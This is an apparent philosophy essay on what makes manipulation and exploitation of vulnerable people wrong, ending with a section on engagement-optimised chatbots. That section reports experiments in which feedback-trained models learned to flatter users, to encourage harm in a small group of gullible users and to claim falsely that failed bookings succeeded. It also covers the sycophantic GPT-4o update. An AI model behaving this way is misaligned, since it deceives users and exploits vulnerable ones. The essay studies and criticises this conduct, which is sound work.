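Barnhill defines a weakness as a trait or disposition that makes someone likely to fall short of the ideals in her earlier definition of manipulation, in a way that typically isn't in that person's interest. She points out that this makes her two definitions almost equivalent. So perhaps the vulnerability account isn't a rival to the trickery account. If we can't define a weakness without saying how people ought to think and feel, the vulnerability account depends on the trickery account's standards.

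This is a serious problem for anyone who uses Barnhill's definition of weakness, but it doesn't show that the two accounts always agree. A condition can make mistakes likely without causing one every time. Helen's exhaustion makes her likely to decide badly, but buying the portrait may be a reasonable decision. Even if it is, Martin has taken advantage of her exhaustion.

Wood's notion of vulnerability depends less on mistakes. Barnhill lists tender-heartedness among the traits that guilt trips target. A tender-hearted person may respond to other people's distress as she should, and that response makes her easy to exploit. We can call her vulnerable without finding anything wrong with her feelings.

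Klenk objects to both Rudinow and Barnhill that manipulation can serve the manipulated person's interests and aims. His example is a nudge that keeps him from booking a transatlantic flight when he is trying to live carbon-neutral. Barnhill can reply that the influence need only work in a way that is *typically* bad for people. The objection is less of a problem for Wood, who holds that an exploiter can use someone without leaving her worse off.

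The vulnerability account still needs a standard for when using a person's vulnerability is unfair or disrespectful. Without one, it would imply that anyone who makes use of another person's kindness acts wrongly, including a hitchhiker. This standard may be no easier to set than the one a trickery theorist needs for when a feeling is unfitting.

### Respect for other people's choices

In *Phishing for Phools*, Shiller and Akerlof argue that sellers will systematically exploit our psychological weaknesses and our ignorance as long as it is profitable. They describe how funeral directors arrange caskets to steer families towards expensive models such as the velvet-lined "Monaco".

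In *Cinnabon, Caskets, Catfood, and the Tyranny of Experts*, a post on the blog Bleeding Heart Libertarians, Sarah Skwire accuses the book's authors of contempt for the decisions of people poorer than they are. She says they object to the Cinnabon chain for luring airport customers with the smell of 880-calorie cinnamon rolls but don't mention the bakery at Whole Foods. She thinks they disapprove of the Monaco casket largely because they find it tacky.

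Skwire compares them to the critics whom Maud Pember Reeves answered in a 1913 book about London's working poor. Some of these families spent up to a tenth of their household budget on funeral insurance, and better-off people called it extravagance. Pember Reeves pointed out that poor families were more likely to lose children and that a pauper's funeral was undignified and disrespectful to the dead. Many of the critics didn't know how these families lived.

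According to The New York Review of Books, Akerlof and Shiller answer the charge of condescension by saying that people make many bad decisions whose results nobody could possibly want. This answer is plausible for a financial crisis but less convincing for a velvet-lined casket, because some people do want one.

Skwire's criticism is a good reason not to infer exploitation from a purchase that we wouldn't make ourselves. It has less force against the argument about Helen, because that argument doesn't assume that portraits are a waste of money. The evidence against Martin is that he chose that evening because he thought she would be more likely to refuse on a different one. She would have the same complaint if he had sold her a savings bond this way.

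Mackenzie and colleagues warn, however, that the label "vulnerable" can lead to stereotyping and unwarranted paternalism. A rule that no widow may buy a portrait for a year would treat every widow as incompetent. Asking Martin not to approach Helen on the evening after the funeral is less insulting, because she could still call him whenever she liked.

### When the weaker party manipulates

The weak also manipulate the strong. Greenspan notes that people have often recommended manipulation to women in particular, in a world where women cannot pursue their ends openly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Len Bowers, a professor of psychiatric nursing, who suggests that prisoners may manipulate as a "low-key way of fighting back" against the system that took their freedom. Children often manipulate because they have no other way to get what they want.

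These examples are consistent with Goodin's view, on which people are vulnerable to particular others in particular respects and need not be powerless. Suppose a prison officer's marriage is breaking up and he is desperate for someone to talk to. A prisoner who listens night after night to get favours exploits the officer's loneliness, even though the officer has more power. The prisoner's lack of other options may partly excuse him.

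Other cases don't involve a vulnerability of this kind. In one of Rudinow's examples, a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward pretends to be suicidal so that a police officer will take him there. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him. He deceived the officer, but he didn't play on any weakness in the psychiatrist's character or state of mind. Noggle hesitates to call such cases manipulation and compares them to herding cattle rather than riding a horse. If the man did manipulate the psychiatrist, people can manipulate without exploiting a vulnerability. The vulnerability account allows for this because it isn't meant to cover every kind of manipulation.

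### Does vulnerability only make other wrongs worse?

A middle position is that vulnerability can make a wrong worse but can't create one. Swindling a grieving widow is worse than swindling a bank, but both are wrong because they are swindles. Mackenzie and colleagues take a somewhat similar view of obligations. They find it more plausible that vulnerability alerts us to other moral claims, such as those based on harm or need, than that it creates obligations by itself.

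On the aggravation view, Martin committed some ordinary fault and Helen's grief magnified it. The fault might be the nuisance of an unwanted sales call, which most people forget by the next day but which is much harder to bear on the evening after a funeral. This would also explain why the leaflet seems nearly harmless, since a leaflet is hardly a nuisance. The view works well for many other cases too, such as lying to a confused patient or sulking at a partner who has nobody else to talk to.

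The polling company's call is harder to explain on the aggravation view. It is the same nuisance to the same grieving woman, so her grief should make it just as bad as Martin's call. But Martin's call is worse, apparently because he is using her grief.

A defender could reply that Martin also breaks a general rule, such as the rule against seeking someone's agreement when you know she is in no state to give it. Similarly, a man who shakes hands very firmly does most people no harm, but if he knows that someone has brittle bones and squeezes anyway, he wrongs that person by breaking the general rule against hurting people. The brittle bones don't create a new rule, but he wouldn't have wronged anyone without them.

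This reply seems right, but it allows most of what the vulnerability theorist claims. She can agree that a general rule explains the wrong. She claims that an act which would be innocent towards most people can wrong someone because of that person's condition, even without deceit or pressure.

Irving's request is a better example of this than Martin's call. Friends often say they wish you wouldn't move away, and there is usually nothing wrong with saying so, which means there is no wrong for grief to make worse. But if Irving asked when he did because he knew Tonya couldn't bear to disappoint him, he used her fear of losing him to settle a decision that could shape years of her life. That seems much worse than selling a widow a portrait. If he asked that week only because her new employer needed an answer by Friday, he may not have exploited her at all.

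## Rival explanations of why manipulation is wrong

If Irving wronged Tonya by using her fear of losing him to keep her from going abroad, we still need to know why that wronged her. Philosophers have proposed several explanations of why manipulation is wrong. Some apply to Irving even though he neither lied nor made threats. According to others, he acted wrongly only if something else also went wrong.

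### Harm

Manipulation often makes people's lives worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it can lead to subordination and even abuse in relationships, and can weaken democratic institutions. If Tonya spends years regretting that she turned the job down, that harm is surely part of what Irving is responsible for.

Harm can't be the whole explanation, though. Suppose the foreign company goes bankrupt a month later, so that Tonya is better off for having stayed. She could be relieved about the job and still resent how Irving got her to refuse it. Someone who explains the wrong by harm could reply that Irving knew nothing about the bankruptcy and took a risk with her future. But this reply doesn't cover people who manipulate someone for that person's own good and are right about what is good for them, like the nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart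 medicine. It would still have been better to persuade him honestly, if she could. For the same reason, showing that nudges benefit people isn't enough to show that they aren't wrongfully manipulative.

Few philosophers, if any, hold that manipulation is wrong only when and because it harms its target. More plausibly, any harm that results makes the manipulation worse. Sunstein (2025), in *Evaluating Manipulation*, combines a welfare-based objection with a Kantian one about agency and dignity.

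If manipulation were wrong only because of the harm it does, exploiting someone could not be wrong in itself either. Martin would have done nothing wrong by phoning the exhausted widow, as long as the portrait was worth what she paid.

### Autonomy

A natural complaint is that the nurse should have let the patient make up his own mind. On this explanation, manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy, a person's ability to run her life by her own judgment. Many medical ethicists hold that consent obtained by manipulation isn't valid, usually for this reason.

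Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing in a 2005 article that our duties not to manipulate or deceive each other have "relatively little to do with the value of autonomy". She first points out that a manipulator doesn't take away the target's ability to choose, and typically depends on it. Irving can't turn down the job on Tonya's behalf, so his plan works only if she decides to turn it down herself.

Buss then denies that autonomous people would rationally refuse to let others manipulate them. She thinks manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and "often quite benign and even valuable". Her main example is romantic love, which people often cultivate, and perhaps have to cultivate, through behaviour we could fairly call manipulative. Someone might wait a day before answering a message to avoid seeming too eager, or choose a restaurant for its candlelight. An autonomous woman might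 much prefer a man who does this to one who lists his merits and faults and asks for her decision.

Defenders of the autonomy explanation can answer both parts. Autonomy involves more than having a choice. If someone lies to a traveller about which platform his train leaves from, the traveller still chooses which train to board, but he doesn't end up where he chose to go. We can reasonably say that he had less control over his life that afternoon, even though nobody interfered with his values or his powers of reasoning. Defenders can also say that the romantic candlelight is harmless because an autonomous person would accept it, and that wrongful manipulation is the kind she wouldn't accept.

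I think the answer about romance weakens the autonomy explanation more than it seems to. An autonomous person would accept some manipulation and reject the rest, so we need to know why she rejects the kind she does. If she objects because the manipulator is using her or betraying her trust, that explains the wrong at least as well as her autonomy does.

Manipulation can also support autonomy. In another version of the story, Tonya has carefully decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into keeping to her decision. He seems to act rightly on the whole, but an honest way of helping would have been better. A defender of the autonomy explanation can account for this by distinguishing Tonya's autonomy that evening, which Irving reduced, from her autonomy over the following years, which he protected. This seems a good answer, although it won't satisfy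 anyone who thinks it is always wrong to reduce a person's autonomy now to protect it later.

The autonomy explanation has more trouble accounting for exploitation. Helen was tired when Martin called, so her decision was perhaps less autonomous than usual. But she would have been just as tired, and her decision just as autonomous, if he had called that evening by chance without knowing that anyone had died, and then he wouldn't have been exploiting her. So the difference between the two calls can't be their effect on her autonomy.

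The wrong might lie in Martin's attitude to Helen's autonomy. Someone who cared about her control over her own life would not pick the hour when she had the least of it. This is a better explanation, but it now depends on what purpose the manipulator thinks other people serve, rather than on whether manipulation reduces their autonomy.

### Using a person's own agency

Claudia Mills writes that a manipulator is interested in reasons as "causal levers", not as justifications. A bad reason can therefore suit him as well as a good one, or better. Fanny Dashwood treats her husband like a machine when she argues against helping his half-sisters, because she doesn't care whether her arguments are good as long as they work on him.

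This explanation connects naturally with Kant's view that respecting people involves reasoning with them. But respect can't require us to offer people only unemotional argument, because then a friend who wept while asking for your help would be treating you disrespectfully. The explanation must show why Fanny acts wrongly and the friend does not.

Massimo Renzo offers a version that doesn't depend on opposing emotion to reason. In *Why Manipulation Is Wrong* (2025), he argues that a manipulator leaves intact the target's practical agency, her capacity to act for reasons, and turns it against her. A thief who pushes you out of your car merely overcomes you, but one who persuades you with a false story to drive it to his garage makes your own thinking and choosing part of the theft. Renzo considers this a Kantian wrong because Kant thought the capacity to act for reasons was central to a person's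 humanity.

Paternalistic manipulation seems to be a counterexample. When Irving keeps Tonya from going back to the abusive partner, he helps her achieve her own goal. Renzo replies that Irving still imposes an end on her, namely that she achieve that goal. Irving cares about her happiness, but doesn't treat her as free to decide whether and how to pursue her own ends.

This is convincing if Tonya might simply change her mind, since a person is entitled to abandon a resolution, even a wise one. It is less convincing if she told Irving in advance, "If I start packing to go back, say whatever you have to." He would then be following her instructions, and it is hard to see what he would be imposing. Renzo could accept this and say that Irving imposes nothing only because she asked him to do it, as when a man asks his friends to hide his cigarettes.

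Renzo may be able to explain the wrong in exploitation, because his definition of manipulation covers getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason. Suppose staying at home was the better choice for Tonya, but she made it only because she dreaded disappointing Irving. Renzo could then fault Irving even if there was no lie, threat or bad outcome.

Helen's case fits his definition less well if she buys the portrait for a good reason. But the idea behind the definition is broader. Martin, too, makes Helen's condition serve his purposes, and he would have been disappointed if it had been better. A vulnerability theorist could use this idea to explain why Wood finds exploitation degrading, but would still have to distinguish Martin from a baker, whose living also depends on other people's choices.

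### Gibert's argument from work and play

Sophie Gibert rejects the standard explanation of why manipulation is wrong, which she calls the "Reasoning View". On this view, manipulation is wrong because it impairs or circumvents the target's practical reasoning, or influences it non-rationally. In her summary of *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation*, which Soziopolis carried in *Philosophy & Public Affairs 51 (2023), 4* (2023), she argues that the view is false and rests on a mistaken belief that manipulation is wrong because it prevents people from acting autonomously.

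Her argument relies on cases in which one person makes another's reasoning worse without doing any serious harm or infringing any of their familiar rights:

- A saleswoman shows a customer the suits first, so that the sweaters and ties will seem cheap afterwards.
- A basketball player taunts a cautious opponent about playing it safe until he tries something risky and fails.
- A lawyer picks an expert witness who is charismatic and a family man, because the jury will like him.
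- A business negotiator plays on the other side's ego.

Gibert's intuition is that nobody in these cases has wronged anyone, even slightly. If manipulation were wrong because it made people reason worse, each case would involve some wrong. But the negotiator would act wrongly if she brought up sensitive facts about the other man's past to make him too ashamed to bargain well. Gibert concludes that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, specifically a right against interference. She calls this the Reductive View.

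In an unpublished manuscript, *Manipulation in Work and Play*, the philosopher W. Jared Parmer (2024) replies to these cases and defends the claim that manipulation is wrong "by default", meaning wrong unless something special justifies or exempts it. The easiest of Gibert's cases for him to answer involves a police negotiator who exploits a hostage-taker's fragile masculinity to get him to surrender. Gibert observes that nobody owes the hostage-taker an apology afterwards. Parmer points out that nobody owes him an apology for locking him up either, even though locking people up is wrong by default.

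Parmer also doubts that the cases from business, court and sport are as innocent as Gibert thinks. Some writers on negotiation think the parties should seek an agreement that suits them both, and would probably object to playing on someone's ego. American judges can exclude relevant evidence if it is too likely to mislead the jury. Referees can penalise a rugby player for faking an injury. Gibert says that nobody could sanction a chess player for picking her teeth to distract her opponent. That may be right, but the opponent could still reasonably call her a bad sport.

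Even if all these tactics are permissible, Parmer thinks conventions can explain why. Knocking people out is wrong by default, but a boxer may knock out his opponent because the convention suspends the usual rule for the sake of the pleasures and skill that the sport makes possible. Similarly, basketball players may give up their claim that opponents not get inside their heads, but only during the game.

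Gibert anticipated something like this. If the players had really waived a right not to have their reasoning made worse, she argues, then any way of making it worse would be legitimate, including shaming them. She thinks it would be mysterious if they had waived the right only for methods that infringe none of their other rights. Parmer answers that permissions are usually limited in this way. If I let you into my house, I haven't allowed you to break down the door. A negotiator whose opponent dredges up his past can complain that she is invading his privacy, even if he can't complain that she is manipulating him.

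This seems a good answer for games, where people know what they are joining. It works less well for the saleswoman, though Parmer says he would treat sales like negotiation. A man who goes into a shop to buy a tie hasn't obviously entered a contest, and he may not know that the order in which he sees things affects what he will pay. I think she wrongs him a little, but if she doesn't, Gibert is right about her.

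Gibert's view also has a problem with cases that are clearly wrong. Molly and her friend Sue are both interested in Tom, who is not tall. Molly tells him, truthfully, that Sue has only ever dated tall men, hoping he will wrongly conclude that Sue isn't interested. Gibert says that Molly infringes Tom's right not to be misled. Parmer thinks this is ad hoc, because Gibert assumes a right against being misled while denying a right against being manipulated, and has no general theory of which rights people have. He adds that people constantly complain about being manipulated. If manipulation itself is never what wrongs them, Gibert should explain why so many people misdescribe their grievances.

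The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that any right Gibert appeals to should be one we already have reason to believe in, and it cites a further critical discussion by Renzo. Renzo's own theory opposes hers. If he is right that a manipulator wrongs people by turning their agency to his own ends, we don't have to find another right that the manipulator infringed.

### Which right would Tonya have?

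On Gibert's view, exploitation without deceit or pressure could still be wrong if it violated a right of the exploited person. None of the familiar rights seems to apply in Tonya's case. Irving didn't mislead her, and he learned of her loneliness as any friend would, so he didn't invade her privacy. And she can't have a right that her friends never ask her to stay.

People may have a right not to be asked for a serious commitment by someone who knows they are in no state to consider it. We have reason to believe in this right apart from manipulation. It would be wrong to get a drunk man to sell his house, even at a fair price, or to ask a dazed accident victim to give up her claim to compensation. If Helen was exhausted enough, she had this right against Martin.

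Tonya is a harder case because she can think clearly. She understands the job and knows what she would be giving up, but she can't bear to disappoint the only person she has left. A right not to have one's vulnerabilities exploited would cover her, and Gibert could accept that right without accepting a right against manipulation as such. But saying that Tonya has this right is hardly more informative than saying that Irving wronged her by exploiting her. We would still need to explain why people have the right, and the most likely explanations are that exploitation is unfair or degrading, which are the answers Goodin and Wood already gave.

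### The vice of manipulativeness

Marcia Baron places the fault in the manipulator's character. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in Aristotle's sense. Manipulative people try to influence others too much, and they go wrong in "how and when and to whom and for what sorts of ends" they do it. The opposite vice is influencing others too little, as when someone says nothing while a drunk guest looks for his car keys.

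Cohen quotes Baron's remark that manipulativeness toward others can reflect "impatience over the nuisance of having to treat them as rational". The remark fits many ordinary manipulators well. A man who loves his wife and thinks her intelligent may still sulk instead of discussing the holidays with her, because a proper conversation would take all evening and he might not get his way.

With Baron's list of ways to go wrong, we can easily explain what was wrong with Irving's request without having to show that he used a forbidden technique. It is fine for a friend to ask you to stay, but Irving asked at a bad time, and he chose that time for a bad reason.

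The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Baron's account doesn't distinguish manipulation from other ways of influencing people too much. A robber does this, as does a man who keeps offering sound arguments after you have told him the matter is none of his business. The objection is serious if we want to define manipulation, but not if we only want to know what is wrong with it, since the robber and the arguer could share a fault with manipulators.

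A more important problem is that Tonya's complaint is that Irving did something to her, not that he has a bad character. She could think him greedy or vain without having any grievance of her own. Baron's account also doesn't explain on its own why that evening was a bad time to ask. It was bad because Tonya was vulnerable to him, so we have to understand what is wrong with using a vulnerability before we can recognise the vice.

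### A friend, a salesman and a therapist

Patricia Greenspan's explanation is closer to Tonya's complaint. She suggests that manipulation, when it is immoral, violates the terms of the relationship between the two people. Because these terms differ between relationships, the same influence can be acceptable in one and wrong in another.

Suppose a lonely widower called Walter talks with someone for an hour every Thursday and is thinking of stopping. The other person says, "I'd miss our talks." In each of the following cases, the statement is true and the speaker knows it will probably change Walter's mind.

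If the speaker is an old friend, there is usually nothing wrong with saying it. Friends' feelings are supposed to count in each other's decisions, and Walter might be hurt if his friend didn't mention them.

If the speaker is a salesman who comes by each week with vitamins, the case is more doubtful. Walter can expect a salesman to praise his vitamins. But the salesman is now making Walter's fondness for him a reason to keep buying, and Walter may be embarrassed to ask whether they could still talk if he stopped. The salesman could put this right by offering to visit even if Walter buys nothing.

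If she is Walter's therapist, she shouldn't say it, at least not as a reason for him to continue. Her remark is the worst of the three, even though it may be the most sincere. Walter pays her so that he can talk for an hour a week without looking after anyone else's feelings, and he told her how lonely he is in order to get help.

The means accounts have trouble with this comparison, since the words, the feeling behind them and their effect on Walter could all be the same. Greenspan's approach explains the difference easily, and on it exploitation can be wrong by itself when the terms of a relationship rule it out. It also explains why friendship permits some kinds of influence and rules out others. Irving was allowed to tell Tonya that he would miss her, which would have made little sense coming from a stranger. But only a friend could have used her fear of losing him, and friends are supposed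 to protect each other from such fears.

It is hard to say what the terms of a relationship are. If they are whatever the two people have come to expect, a husband who has sulked for thirty years doesn't violate them by sulking again. Greenspan's talk of unfair terms suggests a better answer, that a relationship's actual terms can themselves be unfair. Her explanation then depends on an idea of fairness that she would have to supply separately. I don't think this counts heavily against her, because we can often tell what fair terms would be without a general theory of fairness. For example, we can see that a therapist shouldn't keep a patient in treatment because the therapist wants company.

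### Cohen's denial that manipulation is typically bad

Cohen (2025) thinks that much of the search for what makes manipulation wrong rests on a mistake, because manipulation is often morally bad but not inherently so.

He argues that manipulation is a cluster concept, which no set of conditions defines, and that acts count as manipulation to the extent that they resemble the clearest examples. A metaphor he calls "mechanification", the idea of operating a person like a mechanism, holds the cluster together. The metaphor suits an act better the more the act has of certain features, including getting into the target's head, exploiting her psychological vulnerabilities, not being transparent, having effects she doesn't want, and departing from what people would expect in the situation. None of these is required, and most come in degrees, so there is no sharp line between manipulation and other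 influence.

Cohen (2026), in *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, holds that exploiting a vulnerability makes an act more like manipulation, but that an act can be manipulation without it. He argues that manipulation can also occur without each of the other features that might make it wrong, such as deceit or disregard for people's autonomy. He infers that manipulation need not be wrong to any degree.

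He then considers whether manipulation might still be inherently bad, even when it isn't wrong, and answers that human life goes better with it. Manipulation is a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would fail or make things worse. A typical example is using non-rational influences to quiet someone's insecurities. Suppose a shy man arrives at a party where he knows nobody, and the host asks him to open the wine. She could do it herself, but she knows he will feel less awkward with a job to do. Telling him he had no reason to feel awkward would probably make him feel more awkward.

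The host has used a weakness to influence how the man feels, and she hasn't told him why, but it would be absurd to say that she wronged him. A vulnerability theorist can agree, since she uses his insecurity to relieve it and gains nothing at his expense. It would be different if she had used his gratitude to get him to spend the evening washing up.

Cohen also rejects the Kantian explanation. Cohen defines manipulation by the metaphor of a machine, but argues in *Manipulation and Respect for Persons* (2025) that it needn't be disrespectful. People at play often influence each other without treating anyone as rational and without any disrespect, and politeness often requires manipulation. For example, a guest who pretends not to notice that her host has been crying steers the conversation for the host's sake, and she shows more respect than if she asked about it.

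His argument that manipulation is indispensable seems weaker. Surgery is indispensable too, but cutting someone open is still bad in one respect, so surgeons make the smallest incision they can. Perhaps we should likewise reassure people without managing them when we can. But I can't find anything to regret in the wine case.

Cohen argues that no single wrong-making feature is common to all manipulation, but he counts exploitation as a wrong-making feature. On this view, manipulation is like driving, which isn't wrong in itself but is wrong when the driver is drunk. He and Gibert agree that we shouldn't condemn an act just because it is manipulation, but both can still condemn Irving. Noggle's Mistake Account, by contrast, traces the badness of manipulation to the badness of mistakes, so it would make it harder to condemn Irving if Tonya made no mistake in staying.

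### The explanations compared

Some of these explanations are compatible, because an act can be wrong in several ways. For cases like Irving's, I think the best explanation combines Renzo's idea of using another person's agency with Greenspan's idea that relationships have terms. Irving used Tonya's attachment to him to settle a decision that was hers to make. As her friend, he should have made it easier for her to disappoint him.

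| Explanation | What makes manipulation wrong | Can exploitation be wrong by itself? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | It leaves people worse off | No, only if it costs them something | Some manipulation benefits people |
| Autonomy | It weakens people's control over their lives | Only if disrespect for that control is enough | The target still chooses, and people welcome some manipulation |
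| Use of agency (Mills, Renzo) | The manipulator makes people's own reasoning serve his ends | Yes, though Renzo's definition may miss choices made for good reasons | Ordinary dealings also rely on other people's choices |
| Rights (Gibert) | It infringes some other right | Yes, if there is a right against it | We need independent reason to believe in that right |
| Character (Baron) | It shows a vice of excessive influence | Yes | A vice doesn't explain the target's own complaint |
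| Relationship (Greenspan) | It violates the terms between two people | Yes, if the terms exclude it | Actual terms can be unfair |
| No inherent wrong (Cohen) | Particular features, when present | Yes | Indispensable practices can still be partly bad |

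## Engagement optimisation and manipulation without intent

Irving knew why he asked Tonya in the evening, and Martin knew why he called Helen after the funeral. But a chatbot can end up using guilt or flattery on lonely people without anyone deciding that it should. A developer only has to measure how long people talk to it and keep whatever makes them talk longer.

### How engagement enters an assistant

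A language model first learns to continue text, and its developer then trains it to be a useful assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this second stage for ChatGPT. The model starts by imitating examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The weight OpenAI gives each signal affects how the assistant behaves.

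Users' reactions can enter this process through ratings. If the company rewards answers that resemble those with a thumbs-up, the model learns to write what people approve of in the moment. Users' reactions can also influence which finished version the company chooses. Before a release, OpenAI gives a new version to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences in side-by-side comparisons and patterns of use. Such an A/B test doesn't train the model, but a company that always keeps the version that scores best will gradually select for whatever the test measures.

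A developer can also reward engagement directly. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how the company Chai Research did this. The company used people's behaviour in conversations to train a second model that predicts how engaging a reply will be. The chatbot then drafted several replies, and the second model rejected low-scoring ones. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, this made the average conversation up to 70% longer and raised retention by more than 30%.

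*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) documents 15 successive versions of a conversational model between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight after its release. The model's developers judged progress partly by engagement in A/B tests, and report that engagement rose while safety and quality did not decline.

There is good evidence that companies select chatbots for engagement, but the claim that they deliberately make chatbots flattering or clingy to keep people hooked rests mostly on inference from commercial incentives. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026), for example, argues that chatbots serve the user's next interaction at the expense of long-term well-being, and that validation keeps people coming back. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that many users think sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, is a deliberate business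 decision, but users' suspicions aren't evidence of what companies decided.

AI companies do have incentives to increase engagement. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI missed its target of a billion weekly ChatGPT users by the end of 2025. But not all incentives favour longer conversations. A subscriber who pays a flat fee costs the company more in computing the longer they talk. Flattery can also drive people away. Some users in the study of sycophancy had stopped using AI for anything emotional because of it.

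OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement". In *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times report reprinted by Khaleej Times, its spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company also looks at whether users return, because this shows that ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to. Often it does, but people also return to things that are bad for them, and a count of returning users doesn't distinguish the two.

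### Twenty lonely users

Suppose a companion chatbot has 1,000 users, and its developer runs an optimiser, a program that tries out different replies and keeps those that increase the total time people spend talking to the chatbot. When a user says goodnight, one of the replies it tries is "Oh. I thought we had the whole evening." This example is invented, but researchers have measured similar replies to goodbyes in real companion apps.

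Of 1,000 users, 980 find the reply mildly annoying and each spend 0.1 minutes less, a loss of 98 minutes. The other 20 are lonely. They feel guilty about leaving and each stay another 15 minutes, which adds 300 minutes. The net gain is 202 minutes, so the optimiser adopts the reply for everyone.

Although 98% of users are talking less, the developer sees an average gain of about 12 seconds per user, which looks like a small improvement for everybody. If the developer had counted how many people stayed longer instead of adding up minutes, the reply would have lost by 980 to 20. When minutes are the measure, seven lonely users in 1,000 would have been enough for it to win.

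An optimiser that can tell users apart gains the full 300 minutes by showing the reply only to the 20. It might identify them by their late hours and long messages, without needing a category for loneliness. The practice also becomes harder to notice, since the 980 users who would have found the reply annoying never see it.

No one in this example chose to exploit loneliness. The developer asked for more minutes of use, and the optimiser compared the totals. But the whole gain came from lonely people, and the reply would have failed the test without them.

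### What happened when researchers trained on user feedback

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on whether training can find such a small group. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training and rarely behaved badly. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the chatbot on these thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

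They chose four kinds of conversation in which they expected trouble:

- Users told a chatbot therapist about something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs, and rated it well if it supported them. It learned to encourage them.
- Users asked for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed where they couldn't see it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through.
- Users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the bad consequences.
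- Users asked political questions that gave away their opinions. The chatbot learned to agree strongly, however extreme the opinion.

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it went on.

In a further test, the researchers made only 2% of the therapy users "gameable", the same proportion as the 20 lonely users in 1,000. Gameable users would reward harmful encouragement, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It could still do this when the users weren't described as gullible.

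Adding safety data did little to fix the problem, even when it made up 75% of the training material. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings, but the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings and started talking users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the problem. When only 2% of users were gameable, the models scored no worse on these tests than before training.

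Williams and colleagues also let a model write out its reasoning before it replied. It almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, and sometimes wrote that it would deceive the user for the user's own benefit. The researchers warn that such written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its answer, so it is not proof of intent.

The experiment shows that training on ratings can teach a model to find a small vulnerable group and treat it differently, but not how often commercial training does so. It involved no real users. In the conversations about smoking and similar topics, the harmful choice always turned out well for the user in the short term, which the researchers admit is unrealistic. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, produced similar results.

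Later studies found related behaviour in other settings. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they affirmed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) used posts from two Reddit forums and found that models become more sycophantic when a message has emotional content. A chatbot may therefore respond differently to an upset user even if it has no profile of them. The paper also describes such systems as adjusting strategically to sustain engagement, but its finding does not establish that they do.

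Sycophancy can also increase when training doesn't reward engagement. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training for warmth made wrong answers about 8 percentage points more likely, and about 11 points more likely when the user had stated a belief. So a chatbot's flattery doesn't show that its developer was trying to keep people online.

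### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of its mistake is the best evidence of how this can happen in a real product. In late April 2025 the company released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release.

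The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

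OpenAI could have caught the model's sycophancy before the release. Some expert testers thought the new version's behaviour felt slightly off, but the automated evaluations looked good and users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in its release process. It relied on the evaluations and the A/B test over the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call". It said that problems with a model's behaviour could in future block a release even when A/B tests looked good.

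According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises the New York Times report, the new version won its A/B tests because users returned more often. The article also says that management released it even though the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that it was too sycophantic. OpenAI, however, says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy. If the press account is right, the company ignored a specific warning, which is worse than misreading a vague one.

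Neither version suggests that anyone set out to flatter users into dependence. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries write in their New York Times report that the company destabilised some users' minds "inadvertently". To call what happened manipulation, we need an account on which people can manipulate without meaning to, or on which a machine can manipulate.

### Recklessness and unconscious motives

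Marcia Baron thinks a manipulator need not intend to lead anyone astray. In her view, it is enough to aim to get the other person to do what one wants, with "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). She adds that the manipulator need not be aware of having this aim.

The developer in the invented example wanted users to stay longer and let a program that measured only time spent choose the method. Whether that was reckless depends on what the developer had reason to expect. A developer who tested two polite goodbyes and was surprised by the result may only have been naive, but one who let the program write its own goodbyes, knowing that many users were lonely, took an obvious risk with them. If a user then complained that the reply made them feel guilty and the developer left it in place, it would be hard to call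 that anything but reckless.

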